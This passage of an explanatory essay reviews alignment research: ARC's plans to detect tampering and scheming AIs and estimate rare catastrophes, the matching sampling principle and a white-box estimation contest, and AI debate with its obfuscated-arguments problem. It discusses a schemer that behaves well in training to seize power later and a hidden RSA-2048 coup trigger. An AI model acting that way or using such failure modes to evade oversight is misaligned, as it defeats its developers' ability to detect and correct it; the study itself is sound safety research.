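ARC's cleverer idea for the general case was that developers could delete parts of the AI's plan and see whether the predicted pictures still agree. Tampering is fragile, because the cameras show different things if the AI tampers with only some of them. The table applies this test to a vault with two cameras.

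| The AI's plan | What the cameras show if developers delete half the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door to keep a robber out | Both show an empty vault | Correctly passed |
| Steal the diamond and tamper with both cameras | One shows a diamond, the other an empty vault | Correctly caught |
| Steal the diamond and hire someone to tamper with both cameras | Both agree, because the person either does the whole job or never starts | Missed |
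| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a robber who tampers with cameras | One shows a fake diamond, the other an empty vault | False alarm |

The last two rows are counterexamples to the simple version of the test. ARC accepted the fourth as a weak spot and had no solution. For the third, it hoped to delete steps such as "the hired person will tamper with the first camera" from the explanation instead of from the plan. Matolcsi couldn't see how this would work. An honest guard's success depends on gravity staying constant, and he had no idea what picture would result from deleting that fact from the explanation. He acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man here.

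Matolcsi also doubted that the method would catch a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can seize power later. Such an AI behaves well because that is the best way to gain power, and it would turn on its developers for the same reason. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would catch the betrayal but also cause false alarms. He never learned why ARC thought a better definition had to exist.

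### Failures too rare to see

The third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, describes a case in which developers can test an AI on only 10,000 inputs and nothing goes wrong. This result had about a 90% chance of occurring if the true rate of catastrophe is one in 100,000, and was almost certain if the rate is one in a trillion. The test can't distinguish the two rates, but over a billion uses the first would mean about 10,000 catastrophes and the second probably none.

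ARC hoped to do better by breaking a rare event into more common parts. Suppose an explanation shows that the AI misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of the 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is

(2/10,000)³ = 0.000000000008

or eight in a trillion. But if one in every hundred extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the chance is two in a million, which is 250,000 times higher. The correlation is a fact about the people writing the prompts, and may leave no trace in the network. ARC's answer was again that it needed to know only as much as the model. Matolcsi thought this was fair, but the model probably doesn't know how often users will provoke it, so the method wouldn't help much with everyday misbehavior.

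Developers could instead use the estimate in training. An attacker would propose kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and developers would train the AI until the estimate falls. Matolcsi objected with an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves perfectly until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored, and then stages a coup. The AI can easily check the factors, but developers can't find them in advance. If they fill the prompt with random numbers of the right length, they have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of hitting a factor. Even a perfect estimate of the risk on such prompts would be so small that training against it would do nothing.

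This objection comes closest to an impossibility result. It has everything a breaker must provide in Christiano's game, and it defeats any version of the method that relies on inputs developers can construct in advance. ARC acknowledged the problem and said it would have to use more sophisticated estimates or rely on anomaly detection.

Other objections in this post show only how hard the task is. Matolcsi considers the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". This could happen in so many unlikely ways that he couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

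ARC had also tried an experiment by then. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) compared several ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular rare word. A method loosely based on ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which draws more samples where the rare event is likely and then corrects for the bias. As Matolcsi pointed out, this was a negative result for ARC. But it was a first attempt with a very simple method, so it shouldn't count for much against the whole agenda.

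### Criticizing a plan you can't restate

Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. He kept putting this off because he never managed to describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the agenda best. He published his posts after leaving because his memories were fading, and warned that they probably contained serious misrepresentations.

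He writes that ARC wants to know "what SGD knows" (SGD is a form of gradient descent), then apologizes for "regurgitating half-remembered words". He had tried for a year to understand the phrase, without success. He did understand the alternative, which was to extract a scheming AI's own estimate of how likely its signal for a coup is to occur. But extracting a model's private beliefs is the ELK problem, which the plan was supposed to solve.

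If someone who spent more than a year on the project couldn't restate the agenda, an outsider probably can't either. ARC can tell any outside critic that they have misunderstood, and nobody else can check. But an outsider can still ask for better evidence without knowing how anomaly detection is supposed to work. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview, pointed out that the whole agenda depended on heuristic explanations, and that only vague arguments supported giving them that role.

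An ARC researcher confirmed in the comments on Matolcsi's posts that they described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. This made the agenda easier to criticize, because ARC couldn't then easily call the posts a straw man. Yudkowsky criticized amplification without such confirmation, and he and Christiano spent part of their exchange discussing what the proposal was. Critics of other unfinished plans would benefit from getting the authors to approve a description first.

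### What ARC conceded

The same researcher then said that the best case for ARC's work was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this framework would probably be useful for something, and he saw anomaly detection and low probability estimation as proofs of concept that ARC might revise.

This protects the agenda from many of Matolcsi's objections but makes its link to safety much weaker. Matolcsi replied that even the smaller goal required a solution to empirical regularities, and asked for a valuable application that didn't. After thinking about it and talking to others, the researcher said that Matolcsi was "basically right". Any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception he could find was estimating the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely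 defined inputs, which he didn't find compelling. A second network could generate the inputs, but it would have learned from real data too, and someone would have to explain it.

He still thought ARC should work on explanations first, because that would make the question of regularities more concrete. But the objection, though it refuted nothing, led him to accept that it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

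### Bolder answers in 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave a fuller reply and described the new answers as less ambiguous and more falsifiable. The researcher wrote that ARC had no clear view in 2025 and that Matolcsi had taken a risk by attributing one to it. If so, Matolcsi failed to restate the plan largely because the plan was unclear.

The biggest change is in what ARC has to explain. It used to think that its explanations would have to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute regularities. Now it proposes to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, it should be able to work out from a chess network's parameters how much less likely the network is to win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games. ARC now accepts brute regularities only in facts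 about the outside world, so it can't use them to excuse a failure on chess.

ARC also thinks it no longer needs capacity allocation within the network. It used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), which takes an explanation π and estimates a quantity X. It now imagines a family of estimators

G_m(X | π)

where m is the amount of computation available. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, π should also have roughly a trillion, and should record the structure that training put there. The endless unimportant details don't have to compete for space in π, because the estimator can deal with them by computing for longer. So nobody has to decide whether gravity deserves an explanation. If the model never learned Newton's theory, it isn't part of the structure that π records.

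The allocation problem does come back when ARC chooses which facts about the world to learn. The comment proposes preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up very little of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts wouldn't accept it as a starting point. This is a substantive answer to Matolcsi's hardest question, but it is untested, and the researcher wanted to postpone it until ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings.

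Mike Winer, another member of ARC, adds a reason for treating the world and the model differently in his overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He argues that gradient descent has optimized the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nature hasn't been optimized to do either. Developers can therefore learn about the world from samples but should examine the model's internals. This distinction is weaker when the model's world contains other AIs, because gradient descent has shaped them too.

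The returning researcher partly narrowed the goal for teleological explanations. If an AI builds another AI to do its job, ARC doesn't promise that the new AI will be aligned. ARC would offer the first AI the same help with alignment that it offers human researchers.

Anomaly detection has fared worst. Winer wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set it aside for the time being, and he listed it as an optional part of the plan. More than three years earlier, ARC had expected significant progress on this step within six months. It had also named anomaly detection as a way around the RSA-2048 example, so that example remains unresolved.

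The remaining plan is to watch the structure that forms during training, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Winer thinks ARC has to watch during training because it may be impossible to recover the structure from a finished network, just as programmers can scramble code so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. Matolcsi had raised the resulting practical risk in a footnote. If AI companies keep building on a model they trained years ago, ARC will have missed the part of training it needed to watch.

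Winer also acknowledged that, for the part of the plan that detects structure, ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He wrote that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC was trying to explain tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi had said that if one method could explain several networks that do different tasks of this kind, he would be extremely impressed and would start to hope that it might extend to realistic models. When he read the 2026 reply, he said he no longer followed the work closely enough to assess it.

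Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he divides the agenda into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. He can give this timeline because ARC now has a precise claim to test, the matching sampling principle, which is roughly that one can always estimate a network's average behavior from its parameters at least as well as by running it on samples.

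## The matching sampling principle: making a hope precise enough to fail

*Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the matching sampling principle, which gave ARC a standard of accuracy it had lacked for years. Under this standard, ARC's estimates should be at least as accurate as those obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

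For rare catastrophes, ARC hopes to do far better than that. Suppose a program flags catastrophic outputs, and an analysis shows that it does so only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the network makes them independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by running the AI would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million, a million for each condition. (They do have to establish the independence, which is where Matolcsi expected such multiplications to go wrong.)

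### The statement

In full, the principle says that, for every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

An architecture is the wiring plan of a network, and θ is the list of numbers that training fills in. The trained network, M_θ, turns two strings of random bits, c and x, into a number. G is given c, which ARC calls the context, and has to estimate the network's average output over all possible x. E_x stands for that average, E_c stands for an average over contexts, and Var_x measures how much the output varies with x. O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

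Both bounds come from sampling. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes Time(M_θ)/ε², and the expected squared error of the result is ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 1/4, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which corresponds to missing the true average by about 0.005.

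Because of the order of the clauses, ARC has to choose G knowing only the architecture. The explanation can depend on the parameters, but it can't be much longer than the network, and the same explanation has to work for every context and tolerance.

### An explanation that contains only the answer

ARC's first draft of the principle had no context, so G had to estimate only one number, the network's average output. π could contain that number and G could copy it, which met the time and error bounds without explaining anything.

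Neyman and his colleagues reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it, so they added c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages to estimate, and π is far too short to list them. ARC was both builder and breaker here. The new statement rules out more than the old one did, which makes this the kind of repair Lakatos approved of.

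The principle only requires that an explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", which requires every training procedure to have a matching explaining procedure that is given the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor longer, and produces a good enough π. If explaining took as long as training, doing both would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small overhead for safety.

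### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling meets the other two. All of its content therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

Informally, a mechanistic estimator G deduces a network's average output from its structure and doesn't generalize from examples. Suppose a network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a crude explanation suggests that the average is 0. G tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. G's estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it has checked only those 100 inputs and has no structural evidence that the others are similar.

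If the network always outputs 1, this answer is absurd. ARC believes that in such a case there is a short explanation from which G could have worked out the right answer. Neyman and his colleagues give an example of how this might work. A circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance about 502 of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given an explanation showing that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it does only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC promises to match sampling in general and hopes to beat it on networks with more structure.

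In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer offers a rule of thumb: never assume that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. He applies it to numbers below 2³⁰, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out gives 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

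Winer lets the estimator pick at random which numbers to check. But Neyman and his colleagues suggest another rough test, that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling, though they admit this isn't entirely correct. Winer's estimator can fail that test.

This means that if only sampling-like methods worked on some network, ARC could avoid a refutation by deciding that one of them was mechanistic after all. The principle is also only a claim that a good estimator exists, so failing to find one never strictly refutes it, and the O(…) in the time bound allows an estimator to be a thousand times slower than sampling. Getting a clear result requires testing a particular method on a particular kind of network with a fixed budget.

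### A conjecture with no undefined words

Also in 2025, Neyman tried to make the no-coincidence principle completely formal in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. His conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3n bits into another so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of them has one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is roughly e^(−1,024), or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have property P anyway, such as one that flips every bit, but that circuit has an obvious structure.

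The conjecture says that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short hint makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

ARC discarded several earlier versions. In one, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but V could have checked this well enough without a hint by trying a few inputs. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher describes another version, about random graphs with far too many triangles. ARC proved that version, but it was true for an uninteresting reason, and ARC moved on to a richer setting.

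If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, V could never accept a circuit that lacks property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a "yes" answer has a short proof, a "no" answer has one too. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. With 99%, V only has to detect some structure that could give a circuit property P, and it can sometimes accept a circuit that lacks P.

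Work on the conjecture has produced partial results. ARC looked at small circuits with property P and could immediately see why each one had it, though larger circuits might be different. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which the 99% can be arbitrarily close to 100%. This gives people who doubt the conjecture more reason to doubt it, but ARC's researchers didn't see why the assumption should hold.

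In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to AI by replacing its circuits with random neural networks. This works only if a network's outputs for different inputs are almost independent. They show that in very wide, deep networks this holds exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on bell-curve inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't average zero, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in a certain set makes all the outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, networks that nobody can explain may be common.

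ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction, though it would first check whether the conjecture was just badly worded. That is a real commitment, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. But a refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem, so it should be hard to find. And if the conjecture is true, ARC suspects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC's fully formal claim may therefore be harder to test than its half-formal one.

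### Networks with random weights

The matching sampling principle has been more useful as a guide to experiments. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In these simple networks, each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU.

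Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values at each layer with summary statistics, then calculates how the next layer changes those statistics. It does this without running the network on any inputs. The first-order statistics are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes longer but gives a more accurate answer if the network is wide enough.

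Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their method can reach a squared error of about ε² in time O(n/ε²), while sampling takes O(n²/ε²). The proof assumes polynomial functions at the neurons and a fairly small error. In experiments at width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to lose to sampling once they tracked fourth-order statistics.

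The method also did well on rare events. With the compute needed to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with the same compute would almost always have produced no such events. ARC's earlier attempt at estimating the probability of rare outputs did worse than importance sampling, but it used trained language models, so the new result doesn't overturn that finding.

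### Sampling fights back

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. This prediction was risky in Popper's sense and mostly checkable even without a definition of "mechanistic".

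Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd compared these estimates with a Monte Carlo reference, computed by running the network on a huge number of random inputs. It also counted the program's arithmetic operations. In both main phases, the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.5 if the program used less than half. The final ranking used new networks to discourage entrants from tailoring programs to the public ones.

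Phase 1 used 32-layer networks, and its results counted against ARC's prediction. In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organizers reported that the best-performing methods tended to be variations on sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry based on the paper by Wu and colleagues. That entry scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, more than ten times worse than the best published entry in the survey.

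The survey covers only people who described their methods. The leaders on the public scoreboard had much smaller errors but published nothing, so they might have used a different kind of method.

One of the strongest published methods shows why the missing definition matters. It runs the network on 66,048 carefully chosen directions and samples nothing at random, so it passes the rough test that Neyman and his colleagues suggested. But it seems to break Winer's rule, because it relies on the network behaving similarly in the directions it didn't try. If a method like this won, ARC and its critics could both claim to have been right.

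For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, and said they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. ARC had said before Phase 1 that its methods broke down with depth, so this limitation was not an explanation invented after a bad result. Wu and colleagues had also conjectured that with L hidden layers, width n and statistics up to order K, the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. The ratio L/n is therefore a rough guide to difficulty.

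| Test | Layers | Width | L/n | Outcome or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 256 | 1/128 | ARC's methods about 1,000 times better than sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 256 | 1/64 | ARC's methods 10–100 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 1/32 | ARC's methods start to lose at fourth order |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | 1/8 | Variations on sampling tend to lead |
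| Contest, Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | Organizers chose it to help ARC's kind of method |

Phase 2 has the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which ARC's methods won easily. The comparison is only approximate, because the conjecture is unproved and the methods' running time also increases with depth. The organizers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. But if variations on sampling win here too, ARC will find it much harder to blame the shape of the network. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

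### From random weights to trained ones

Even if mechanistic methods clearly win in Phase 2, we would learn little about the networks ARC cares about. The explanation, π, is empty for random networks, so these tests check only the estimator, while ARC needs the explanation to detect a hidden motive.

There is much less evidence from training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees no longer apply once the weights start to change. ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the statistics that matter may be of high order. In 2025, it reported substantial progress with a different method,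 but no full solution.

ARC is betting that it can start with random networks and adapt its methods to each step of training, treating the weights as a learned structure plus a random remainder. This approach requires methods that can handle the random part, so persistent failure on deep random networks would count against the agenda more than success on shallow ones would count in its favor. Random recurrent networks would be a harder test. They apply the same weights repeatedly, and structure can arise in them without any training. ARC thinks solving this case might be major progress towards the full principle.

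In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which extend well beyond random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, he defines these goals as automatically explaining trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

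His 6–12 month forecast for recognizing failure runs until August 2027, but he doesn't say in it what result would count as failure. He comes closer in the comments, where he says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. These include the tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, one with only 432 parameters. ARC could make the forecast much easier to check by choosing some of these networks now, setting a computing budget, and committing to give up its bet on finding explanations if it can't match sampling on them by the deadline.

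## Debate: a flaw found by experiment and pursued by proof

ARC took years to turn its hope about explanations into a statement precise enough to be disproved. Debate, another training scheme that Christiano helped invent, was supported by a theorem from the start. The theorem's weak point was an assumption about the debaters, and researchers learned how much it mattered through experiments in which people debated physics questions.

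### A theorem about perfect players

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and developers train both AIs to win. The judge may not understand the whole question, but each debater can attack the weakest part of the other's case, then the weakest part of the reply, until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to check.

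*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the program uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

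The 2018 proposal supported this idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose we want to know whether the first player can always force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each move. There are 10⁴⁰ possible games, far too many to examine. Instead, two debaters who disagree about the answer can play one game against each other, with the one who says yes moving first. If the first player can force a win, that debater has a winning reply to every move. If not, the other debater can always prevent the win. The judge only has to watch 40 moves and see who won.

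Problems like this one belong to a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with modest computing time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. But perfect play in the board game means finding the best move among 10⁴⁰ possible games, so the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

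Nobody expected real AIs to have that. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explained that they had instead hoped an AI might learn a clever way of thinking about a problem that would take a person an enormous number of steps to spell out. In a debate, the AI could then spell out only the parts that its opponent disputed.

### Arguing about icebergs

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. They used physics questions about things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than either debater.

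The team recruited judges through an online service, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. So it kept only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

The team repeatedly changed the rules because the dishonest debaters kept finding ways to cheat. The table lists the main changes that Barnes and Christiano describe.

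| What the dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both debaters state separate claims and objections, and the debate continues with just one of them |
| Make claims that are all true but create a false impression | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support, and the honest debater can take the debate there |
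| Say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made |
| Return to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% would be right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

Some arithmetic explains the last change. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the overconfident debater looks better 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, that debater gains only about 0.02 points each of those times and loses about 5.3 points each of the other two. Over 100 such claims, the gains total about 2 points and the losses nearly 11.

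Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates needed a substitute for the third change. One option was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The teammate had to answer questions about what the statement meant without knowing which meaning would now help their side.

Barnes and Christiano put all five changes into one set of rules, so they couldn't use a fix against one objection and drop it for the next. This distinguishes the changes from the free variables that Yudkowsky complained about in amplification. Some of the changes also led to new results. Cross-examination, the third change, extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which the full argument for an answer can be exponentially long. Lakatos wanted patches to add this kind of content, although the extended theorem still assumed unlimited computing power.

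Screening the judges is harder to classify. Barnes and Christiano listed it among the practical problems of working with people, but if debate itself needs attentive judges who reason well, developers who use it would need them too.

The patches also helped by removing the easy tricks. Dishonest debaters could still win in one other way, and the team had no fix for it.

### A mistake that neither side can find

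The remaining trick is to build a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know that the answer is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their recipe goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
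3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for each of these new claims, as many times as you like.

The recipe works exactly in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle, with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater then splits both claims in the same way, using new statements with a 50% chance of being true. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Still only one is false, and no one can say which.

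The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. That would be enough if this were true only of dishonest arguments, but honest arguments can also have many steps that all have to be right. An expert often knows an answer through intuition built up over many similar problems. A layperson can't check that intuition, so the expert has to replace it with a chain of small steps. Two honest physics arguments that the team wrote out already had 20 to 30 steps, with much of the argument still missing.

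A dishonest opponent can attack such an argument by claiming that it contains a fatal mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge then hears one debater say that it is probably sound and the other say that it probably isn't, and neither can point to a mistake. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

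The judge's own mistakes make this worse. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest debater. In an argument with 1,000 steps, a judge who gets 1% of them wrong makes ten mistakes, which could easily hide the one real flaw.

RSA-2048, which was also a problem for ARC's plan to estimate rare risks, is a simpler example. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show that such factors exist without finding them, and defends the test with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it.

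The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong. But a debater who could reliably tell which one, and keep doing so as the ranges got smaller, could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater says that one of the honest debater's steps must be wrong too, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The judge could then treat the absence of a known flaw as good evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. That is a fair objection to this example, but checking every step wouldn't work for a very long proof.

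The physics questions were the stronger evidence. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to find the flaws. But when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". A better physicist might have found the flaws quickly. The experiments make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is. Under Christiano's own worst-case standard, a plausible problem was enough to count against debate. He and Barnes thought that iterated amplification had the same problem.

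### One flaw among N steps

Suppose an argument has N steps and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks k different steps at random finds the mistake with probability

k / N

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, the judge has to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. A debater can produce about a million steps by splitting a claim in two and then splitting every resulting part again, for 20 rounds in total. The judge would then need to check about 950,000 steps for the same chance.

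A debater who knew where the mistake was in a million-step argument could lead the judge to it in 20 choices. Debate was supposed to work because the judge would only have to follow those 20 choices instead of checking a million steps. But a debater who has to guess at every split has one chance in a million of reaching the mistake.

Arguments with many mistakes are much easier to refute. If 5% of the steps are wrong, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or so robust that only many mistakes could make its conclusion wrong. When debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a written proof short enough for a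 fast checker.

They also noted that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need a clever debate. Both debaters can instead write out their whole arguments, and an AI trained to imitate a human checker can check them.

### Writing everything down

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed that idea into doubly-efficient debate, published in 2024. A debater has to write out the full argument in enough detail for humans to judge, and the opponent looks for a faulty step. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against a much more powerful opponent.

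This solves the problem but gives up the main attraction of debate. In the programming example, the first AI would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. The scheme therefore doesn't help with questions whose full argument is too long to write.

### A critic who gives odds

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, brings back the splitting but changes the critic's job. The critic no longer has to find the mistake. Call the debater who makes the argument Alice and the critic Bob:

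1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into q subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare the answer that Bob's new probabilities imply with the probability he gave before. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other.
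5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the final claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's probability for it compares with the verdict.

Alice's reward in each round is

rᵏ × s × (the answer implied now − Bob's earlier probability)

where s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The number r is less than 1 and k counts down to zero, so later rounds are worth more. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 70%. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she earns 0.4 on average, multiplied by rᵏ. Whatever she earns in these rounds, Bob loses.

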